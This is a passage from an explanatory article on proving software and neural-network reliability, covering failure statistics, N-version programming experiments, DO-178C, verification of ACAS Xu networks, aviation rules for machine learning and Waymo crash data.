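According to this line, each bug is about four times rarer than the one before. With ten inputs a second, a ten-hour flight has 360,000 inputs, so the target of 10^-9 per flight becomes 2.78 × 10^-15 per input. Bug 24 is the first with a rate below that, so developers must find and remove 23 bugs. The 23rd has a rate of 9.38 × 10^-15, so finding it would take about 1.07 × 10^14 inputs on average, or 340,000 years at ten a second. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug that must be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

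The model saves so little time because the last bug removed always has a failure rate still above the target. If each bug is four times rarer than the one before, the last one causes failures at most about four times as often as the target allows. Finding it therefore takes at least a quarter of the 1.14 million years needed to observe one failure at the target rate.

The extrapolation is also optimistic. Between the third bug and the sixth, the rate fell by a factor of only about 1.5 per bug. Littlewood found the same slowdown in a command and control system. After 6,380 seconds of testing, its estimated average time between failures was 289 seconds, and almost twelve times as much testing raised this to only 1,054 seconds. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves reliability less. In a large set of IBM problem reports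 that Littlewood cites, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Any repair may also introduce a new fault, whose seriousness can't be predicted from the earlier trend.

### Independent versions with the same mistakes

Hardware engineers reach very low failure rates by combining less reliable parts. They let three computers vote, so the system fails only if at least two fail together. If each fails independently with probability 10^-6, the probability that at least two fail together is about 3 × 10^-12. Testers could measure the failure rate of a single computer and calculate the system's rate from it.

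Three copies of the same program would all fail on the same input, so redundancy requires different programs. In N-version programming, separate teams write their own versions from one specification, and a voter picks the majority answer. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the flaps and slats of the A310, but they disconnected the system when they disagreed instead of taking a vote.

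*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Working from the same specification and without discussing it with each other, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a small anti-missile program that reads radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a carefully checked reference program.

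Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 127, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer with rounded numbers. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. These students had not copied from each other, and programs from both universities shared the faults.

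Programs can fail together even without a shared mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs independently fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and never on the easy ones. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Both fail on a hundredth of the hard inputs, or one input in 10,000. Multiplying their overall failure rates would give only one in a million.

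Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had tested only one small program, and had claimed only that multiplying the versions' failure probabilities could greatly overstate the benefit of voting, not that voting was useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They varied the agent software, the language model and the programming language. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests.

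| | Students (Knight and Leveson) | AI agents (Ron and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Versions in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst version, per million cases | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Cases on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected from independent failures | 127 | 115 |

Many of the agents' programs checked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size by using the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains the points. Programs written by different companies' models in different languages failed on exactly the same cases.

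Voting still helped. On average, a single version failed 387 times per million cases, and a group of three failed 131 times. Much of this gain came from outvoting the worst version. Excluding that version, the average for single versions would have been 173. If the versions had failed independently, the average group of three would have failed about 0.3 times per million cases, over 400 times less often than it did.

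Experiments cannot establish that software versions fail independently enough for aircraft. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours, while two fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who concluded from this that the versions were independent would estimate the joint failure rate at 3 × 10^-10 per hour, but the true rate is more than 300 times higher.

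### What a clean record says about the future

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with what an assessor believed beforehand. Suppose the assessor knows nothing about the failure rate and treats all rates as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is t/(t + s), so the system has only a 50:50 chance of running as long again without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another billion failure-free hours is about one in a million.

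An assessor usually knows something about a program, such as how carefully its developers wrote and checked it. But it is hard to turn that knowledge into a probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian methods require only the few beliefs that the assessor can defend, and calculate the worst result consistent with them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives this worst case for any number of such beliefs.

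A single belief can make a large difference. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the program is perfect, meaning that it will never fail in its intended use, and has no view about how bad it is otherwise. In the worst case, the remaining 10% sits on one failure probability x. After k clean runs, the chance that the next k are also clean is

[0.9 + 0.1(1 − x)^(2k)] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − x)^k]

If x is large, the program would probably have failed already, and if x is tiny, it will probably not fail in the next k runs either. The worst case is a value in between, and even then the chance of no failure in the next k runs is 97%, compared with 50% for the assessor who knew nothing. For a future ten times as long as the test, the chance is 93%, and it never falls below 90%, however long the program runs.

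This may be enough for aircraft. If all aircraft of one type fly a total of 100 million hours, a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour gives a 90% chance that the failure never happens. Confidence of 90% that the software is perfect gives at least as good a chance. Engineers then need to justify a belief about whether faults exist, which most of their evidence already addresses, rather than a failure rate they cannot measure.

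The result still depends on where the 90% comes from and the tests being independent. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that ignoring even slight correlations between tests can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that for a cautious assessor who allows for correlation, further clean runs can eventually lower confidence. A very long clean run might mean that the program is good, or only that the tests were too similar.

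It is easiest to believe that a program has no faults when the program is simple. Sizewell B's main shutdown system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody would claim that it has no faults, but its hard-wired backup is much simpler. Littlewood gives an example in which the main system fails on one demand in 10,000 and there is a 1% chance that the backup has a fault. Even if a faulty backup failed every time the main system did, the chance of both failing on a given demand would be only one in a million.

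This calculation also multiplies two small probabilities, but it avoids the problem Knight and Leveson found, that a hard input can make two programs fail at once. The backup's perfection does not vary from one input to the next, so Littlewood considers independence much more plausible here. The 1% figure is harder to defend. Assessors might base it on a proof of the backup's design, but Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody records how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

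### Measuring where it is practical

One response to these limits is to leave software out of the calculations. Ashmore (2014) objects in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that this can lead engineers to improve the wrong part. For example, a system might fail if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. Part C has a failure rate of 10^-5 and the backup 10^-2. Engineers sometimes give the program an absurdly low rate, such as 10^-31, so C looks like the only part worth improving. If the evidence supports only 10^-2 for the program, the program and its backup fail together at a rate of 10^-4. That is ten times the rate for C, so the engineers should improve the program or its backup first.

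An estimate within a factor of ten would be enough for such decisions, and testing can provide one for many small programs. Ashmore, who worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, tested a control algorithm already in service at 320 cases a second on each processor core. Claiming a failure probability of 10^-6 at 99% confidence requires 4.6 million tests without a failure, which would take under eight minutes on 32 cores. A program that takes only three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags has 2^27 possible inputs, and the same computer could test them all in less than four hours.

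Ashmore does not expect this to work for all software. A failure rate per hour, unlike one per demand, would take millions of hours of testing to confirm. But if software only has to trigger an emergency action, there may be few enough triggering inputs to test them all, even if there are too many other inputs to test.

### What DO-178C requires

Aviation regulators base approval on how developers build and check the software. The main standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 to replace DO-178B of 1992. It sorts software into levels by the effect of a failure, from A, which could destroy the aircraft, to E, which has no effect on safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, and people other than the developers must check many of them.

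Much of the work is tracing requirements to code and tests. Developers break each requirement for the aircraft system into software requirements, then into more detailed ones, and finally into code. They record every link in both directions, so a reviewer can start from any requirement and find the code that implements it and the tests that check it, or start from any line of code and find the requirement that justifies it. These records reveal requirements that have no test and code that no requirement calls for.

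Developers must write the tests from the requirements and only then measure how much of the code they ran. If some code did not run, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. This is a better use of coverage than the one Kaner complained about, where developers write tests to reach a high figure.

Level C requires tests to run every statement, and level B also requires them to exercise both outcomes of every decision. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show, for each condition in a decision, that changing that condition alone can change the outcome.

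The decision "(A and B) or C" has eight possible combinations of conditions, but four tests are enough for modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). With 1 for true and 0 for false, these tests are 110, 010, 100 and 101. The first two differ only in A and have different outcomes, so they show the effect of A. In the same way, 110 and 100 show the effect of B, and 100 and 101 show the effect of C. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations, but 11 tests can be enough.

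MC/DC is good at exposing a condition that is missing, redundant or wrongly combined with others, but it does not address the values inside a condition. Myers's faulty check "a − b < c" is a single condition, and the two tests that missed the mistake also satisfy MC/DC.

### Whether the process delivers the target

DO-178C does not convert its 71 objectives into a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that the available methods for predicting reliability "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". DO-178B had taken the same position. Littlewood and Strigini summed up this position as requiring a very low failure probability, admitting that nobody can prove it, and accepting other, insufficient evidence instead. Some readers called this a caricature. Others used the same arguments to defend the standard, since it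 makes little sense to demand an impossible demonstration.

Littlewood agrees that good practice is necessary but sees no evidence that it is sufficient. Few organisations have published data on how reliable their software was in service after a particular development process. Even with such data, an average over past projects would leave the reliability of the next one uncertain. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) suggest that following a standard gives confidence that the software has no faults, and that a conservative Bayesian calculation could turn this confidence into a prediction. They proposed an experiment to test this theory. If they are right, following the standard could justify the 90% figure in the earlier example.

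Littlewood, a critic of the standard, wrote in 2000 that the safety records of recent airliners had vindicated the claims made before they entered service. These records are encouraging but too short to confirm the target. If 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year, they accumulate 15 million hours a year. Ten years without a catastrophic software failure would show at 95% confidence that the rate is below 2 × 10^-8 per hour, twenty times the target. Confirming the target would take 200 years without such a failure, with no change to the software. A clean record also does not show how much the standard contributed, because pilots and backup systems can stop a software failure from becoming an accident.

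In October 2008, the flight computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pushed the aircraft's nose down in cruise, injuring more than 100 people. A faulty sensor unit had sent brief false readings, and the software could not handle two of them 1.2 seconds apart. Australian investigators knew of no other such case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, which gives a rate of about 4 × 10^-8 per hour. The event does not count against the target for catastrophic failures because the aircraft landed safely, but it shows that a fault this rare can still injure people.

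In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that it was too high. The software did what its requirements specified. The DO-178C standard governs how developers turn requirements into code, so full compliance with it would not have corrected a requirement to rely on one sensor.

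## ACAS Xu: a neural network small enough to prove things about

DO-178C relies on tracing code back to requirements, which doesn't work for a neural network. The network's behaviour comes from thousands of numbers, called weights, that a training program has adjusted to fit examples, and no requirement explains the value of a particular weight. Researchers have still proved properties of some small networks. The most studied are in a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft.

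### From a two-gigabyte table to 45 networks

Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. ACAS X is a newer design, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. It chooses between five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can stay on course. Engineers calculated a score for each piece of advice in a vast number of situations, with the lowest score being the best, and stored the scores in a table.

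The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for current avionics. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes neural networks that approximate the scores and did as well as the table in simulation. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) lists seven quantities that describe each situation. For two of them, the designers used a fixed set of values: five for the previous advice and nine for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. They trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft) and returns five scores. Together, the 45 networks fit into 3 megabytes.

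The networks can be checked against every entry in the table. If each score takes four bytes, the table has about 500 million scores, five for each of 100 million situations. A network needs about 13,000 multiplications per situation, so a processor core that does a billion multiplications a second could check the whole table in about 22 minutes. But real encounters fall between the table's entries, where a network could behave differently, and five 32-bit inputs have 2^160 possible combinations, too many to test. Katz and colleagues mention an earlier certification effort that used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out errors in the situations between those simulated.

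### Units that switch on and off

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. The ACAS Xu networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

A ReLU is therefore either on or off. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, each output of the network is a linear formula, in which each input is only multiplied by a constant. Each ACAS Xu network has six layers of 50 units, or 300 in all, so there are up to 2^300 patterns, about 2 × 10^90.

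With only five inputs, the network cannot produce all of these patterns. Each unit in the first layer divides the five-dimensional input space with a flat cut, and the layer's 50 cuts make at most about 2.4 million pieces. Each later layer can divide every piece again in the same way, so six layers can produce at most about 2 × 10^38 patterns. That is still roughly half the number of pairs of 64-bit numbers.

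### Counting neurons instead of lines

Code coverage is almost useless for such a network because every input goes through the same multiplications and additions, so a single test can run every line. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. A standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits reached 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% neuron coverage on three networks, so the measure at least shows that something remains untested. Researchers soon added finer versions, and *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes several, including a counterpart of the MC/DC coverage that aviation software needs.

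These measures have turned out to be poor guides to finding errors. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of different test sets with the number of faults they revealed, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that coverage is only weakly correlated with how robust a network is. *D-Score* (2023) cites evaluations in which higher neuron coverage was associated with fewer detected defects and less natural test inputs.

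One likely reason is that the list is too short. Switching each of 300 units on and off gives only 600 items, and a few tests may cover them all. But an error can depend on a combination of units and on their exact values. The slice number in FFmpeg caused a similar problem for branch coverage.

Gradient-based methods look for errors by calculating which small change to an input would push the network most strongly towards a wrong answer. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, found that these methods were more effective than coverage-driven ones. However, retraining a network with gradient-based methods did not repair the errors that coverage-driven testing had uncovered, so coverage may still lead testers to errors of a different kind.

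### How Reluplex searches for a violation

Katz and colleagues sought proof with a program called Reluplex, which checks properties written as linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. One property concerns an intruder that is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3 degrees) of straight ahead, and approaching on a nearly opposite heading, with both aircraft flying fast. In this situation, the network must not give "clear of conflict" the lowest score.

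To prove the property, Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. Such an input must meet all the conditions on distance, direction, heading and speed, and the network must give "clear of conflict" a score no higher than any of the other four. If no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the region.

The simplex method, a standard technique for solving systems of linear constraints, could settle this quickly if the network had no ReLUs. Each ReLU is linear once it is known to be on or off, so a program could try both states of every unit, but that might mean solving 2^300 linear problems. Reluplex starts without choosing any states. It temporarily allows a unit's output to differ from what its input should produce, and repairs these mismatches one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off, only after working on the same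 unit five times.

Reluplex also tracks the range of values each variable can still take. If a unit's sum can no longer be negative, the unit must be on, and Reluplex doesn't need to split it. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle all the others. Reluplex proved the property about the approaching intruder for 42 networks in under eight hours, averaging about 1,240 splits per network.

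General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. Katz and colleagues tested five of them on eight simple properties, with a limit of four hours per property. The best of the five solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds.

No known method is fast on every network, because the general problem is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues proved this by turning a famously hard puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a whole list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a ReLU can check a clause with three terms by calculating

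1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

The result for each clause is 0 if all three of its terms are false and 1 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, so its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. An extra part of the network rules out inputs that are not close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. Trained networks are often much easier to verify than this worst case.

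### What Reluplex proved

The longest of the ten sets of checks covered the requirement that the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below a fixed limit when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks in a total of 4.6 days and ran out of time on the other four.

Two of the other properties were false. The first was that "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice. The violation of the second property was a real error. When the previous advice was a weak left turn, one network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

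Each proof covers every input in its region, but the regions can be small. The region for the approaching intruder covers about one 40-millionth of the full range of distances, directions, headings and speeds, although it is a particularly dangerous part. The proofs are also only about the advice. Whether an aircraft that follows it will avoid a collision depends on how both aircraft move, a question Katz and colleagues left to future work.

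### Bound propagation by hand

The most successful verifiers now use bound propagation, which sends a whole range of inputs through the network at once. A network with one input x and two units is enough to show how it works. The units receive x and −x, and the output is the sum of theirs:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose x is between −1 and 2, and the property to prove is that y never exceeds 2.5. The first unit's output is between 0 and 2, and the second's is between 0 and 1. Adding the upper limits gives y ≤ 3, which is too high to prove the property. The bound is loose because adding the limits treats both units as able to reach their maximum together, when at most one of them can be on for any given x.

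One remedy is to split the problem on the first unit:

- If it is on, x is between 0 and 2. The second unit is then off, so y ≤ 2.
- If it is off, x is between −1 and 0. The second unit gives at most 1, so y ≤ 1.

Together these cases cover every x, so the property holds. Two units could have required four cases, but fixing the first also fixed the second. In this procedure, called branch and bound, the verifier splits any case whose bound is too loose, calculates new bounds, and continues until it has proved every case or found a violation.

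The other remedy is to use sloping lines as bounds. Between −1 and 2, the graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line joining its end points, so ReLU(x) ≤ 2(x + 1)/3. Similarly, ReLU(−x) ≤ (2 − x)/3. Adding these gives y ≤ (x + 4)/3, which is at most 2 because x ≤ 2. This proves the property without any splitting, because both bounds depend on x and so preserve the link between the two units. In large networks even the best lines are often too loose, so verifiers combine them with splitting and use graphics processors to handle many cases at once.

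### The 2026 verification competition

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compare 13 verifiers. Three of them solved all 186 ACAS Xu cases, which use the same ten properties as Reluplex. One of the three, PyRAT, proved the property about the distant and slower intruder for all 45 networks, taking less than three seconds for each. The properties that apply to only one network show how much faster verification has become:

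| Situation and required advice | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near intruder from the left: strong right turn | Proved in 5.4 hours | Proved in 3.2 seconds |
| Distant intruder: clear of conflict | Proved in 50 hours | Proved in 10.3 seconds |
| Large vertical separation: no strong turn | No answer | Refuted in 1.8 seconds |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | Refuted in 11 hours | Refuted in 1.4 seconds |
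| Near intruder after a weak right: strong left turn | Proved in 28 hours | Proved in 2.1 seconds |

PyRAT ran on newer hardware with a graphics processor, and its times exclude start-up, so better methods account for only part of the difference.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main part of the competition, or 94%. A case counts as solved if the verifier either proves the property or finds a valid violation. The winner's results on networks of different sizes were:

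| Networks | Parameters in each | Inputs | Cases solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters (the weights and constants) is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its cases change only a single pixel. The transformers are small, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. Large language models are also transformers, with many billions of parameters. The organisers of several benchmarks had removed the easy cases, so solve rates on ordinary images would be higher.

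Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. This calls for caution because the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known violations, so false proofs could go unnoticed. Verifiers have bugs too, and eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer and NeuralSAT gave 94. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although the AI coding agent Claude Code wrote it over two months.

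One benchmark checks the verifiers by turning 3-SAT problems with known answers into networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their proof. Four tools solved all 100 problems. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to support their positive answers with proofs that a proof checker can confirm.

### Rounding near the boundary

Many verifiers treat a network's values as exact real numbers, but computers round them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it first subtracts the two large numbers. Different machines may add the terms of a unit's sum in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs. These errors don't matter if the proof leaves a margin larger than they are. Otherwise, a property that is true in exact arithmetic can fail on a computer.

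The competition ran into this problem when judging violations. In earlier years it accepted inputs that broke their conditions by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and in principle both could be right. Since 2026, inputs must meet their conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network on a fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still have no verdict that holds for every implementation.

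The verifier's own arithmetic can also go wrong. Reluplex used floating-point numbers because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations if the error exceeded one in a million. Katz and colleagues note that this increases confidence but does not guarantee a correct result. PyRAT can allow for rounding in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor.

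### One image and its neighbours

For image classifiers, the usual property to prove is local robustness, meaning the network's answer stays the same if no pixel of a given image changes by more than a set amount. A 32 × 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 brightness values, each from 0 to 255. If every value can go up or down by one step, a single proof covers more than 10^1,465 images.

But all of those images look the same to a person. A new photograph of the same object will usually differ by more than one step in many pixels, so the proof does not apply to it. Proofs for larger changes are possible but harder. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained to make such proofs easier. It classified 57% of the test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 35% of them that the classification was correct and would stay the same if every value changed by up to eight steps.

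Katz and colleagues also tried to prove global robustness, which requires any two similar inputs, anywhere in the input space, to get similar outputs. The verifier has to analyse two copies of the network together, and the researchers succeeded only with small networks. Even global robustness would not show that the answers are right, because a network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust.

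### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

In ACAS Xu, the condition "an intruder is straight ahead and approaching" can be written as limits on five measured quantities. Nobody knows how to write "there is a pedestrian in this picture" as limits on pixel values, because a pedestrian can be near or far, in any clothing, in the dark or half behind a parked car. People can recognise a pedestrian but cannot write down the rule they use, so developers train a network instead of programming the rule by hand.

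A person can still say whether a picture shows a pedestrian, so testers have an oracle for the images they try. But labels for a million images don't specify the correct answer for all the others, and without a specification a verifier can only prove partial properties such as robustness. ACAS Xu also had the original table as a reference, so its developers could tell that the advice after a weak left turn was an error. Most learned systems have neither a reference table nor just a few measured inputs.

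Some researchers get around this with a second network. In one competition benchmark, a network generates pictures of a car ahead from five numbers, one for the car's distance and four for the surroundings. Another network then estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs and checks whether the estimate is close to the input distance. α,β-CROWN proved this in eight of the 21 cases and found violations in 12. But such a proof covers only pictures that the first network can generate, and nobody has a specification for how well they match what a real camera would record.

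### New aviation rules for learned systems

The aviation industry wants to use machine learning for this kind of task. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives perception in poor visibility as an example. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that breaking requirements down step by step, as developers do for conventional systems, may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data.

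In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June 2026 EASA published a draft of its latest guidance for comment. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

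EASA wants developers to state what a system is for and the conditions in which it will operate, and to show that their data represent those conditions. Developers also have to explain how they selected and labelled the data, test the system's robustness, and monitor its performance in service. The data therefore serve partly as a specification. Representative data can support only a modest statistical claim. By the same rule as for conventional software, a network must process about three million correctly labelled images without an error to show, at 95% confidence, that it makes fewer than one error in a million images.

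The industry standard for developing such systems is still a draft. A joint committee of the European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE International has been working on machine learning since 2019. Its standard will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments until mid-September 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) then aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists a target of 31 December 2026, with supporting reports on use cases and reinforcement learning due in mid-2027.

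## Self-driving cars: how many test miles are enough

Nobody can specify in pixels what a pedestrian looks like, so the developers of a self-driving car cannot prove that it will always recognise one. But they can record its crashes and apply the statistics that engineers used for the shutdown software at Sizewell B, which also work for learned systems. In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show in this way that they are as safe as human drivers, and concluded that it would take far too long. Ten years later the robotaxi company Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has driven far enough to test that forecast.

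### RAND's calculation

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) began by asking how many miles a fleet must drive without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. The 3/p rule gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

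This is the easiest case, because a real fleet will have some fatal crashes. To show that it is safer than human drivers, its death count must then be lower than theirs by more than chance can explain. Suppose its true death rate is 20% lower. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would have about 124 deaths and the fleet about 99. A count of 99 typically varies by its square root, or about 10, so the gap of 25 is two and a half times the usual variation. If H is the human rate and λ the fleet's, the number of miles needed is

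n = λ × (2.487/(H − λ))^2

The constant 2.487 gives the tester an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence.

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
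| Rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |
| Rate below the human one, if it is truly 80% lower | 580 million | 8 million | 3.3 million |

The last row extends RAND's calculation to a much safer car. It uses exact probabilities because the formula is unreliable for very small counts. Such a car needs about a twentieth as many test miles as one that is 20% safer.

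Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety", at least before releasing their cars to the public. Automotive Fleet quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. The safety engineer Peter Bishop disagreed. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016), he suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since driverless cars would still have the seat belts and airbags that keep most crashes from being fatal. He estimated from RAND's graph that about a million miles would be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each.

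### What 271 million driverless miles show

Bishop was closer to the truth about injuries. By October 2023 Waymo's cars had driven 7.1 million miles with nobody at the wheel. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. Over 7.1 million miles, that is about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 20. If Waymo's cars crashed as often as human drivers, the chance of seeing 3 or fewer crashes would be about three in a million.

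A later peer-reviewed paper from largely the same group, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. According to *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, an article on the trade site eWeek, the paper found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

Waymo now publishes results for 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, using the same methods. About a third of the miles were in Phoenix, and most of the rest were in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo reports. The intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's own count.

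| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

The count of three could rise, because Waymo adds a crash to the last row only once it has the police report. But even ten such crashes would be 83% fewer than expected.

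All three rows count crashes regardless of fault. Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, where the reduction is only 48%. A driverless car has less control over whether it is hit from behind than over whether it hits the vehicle in front.

These are Waymo's own figures, so an independent check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did one in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. Until June 2025, companies had to report even minor driverless-car crashes to the federal government, while human drivers often don't report theirs. The researchers therefore read 736 crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted doubtful cases as crashes that would have been reported, which raised the driverless cars' crash rate. Over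 about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% lower than human drivers' (95% interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven too few miles for the figure to mean much.

### How much depends on the human benchmark

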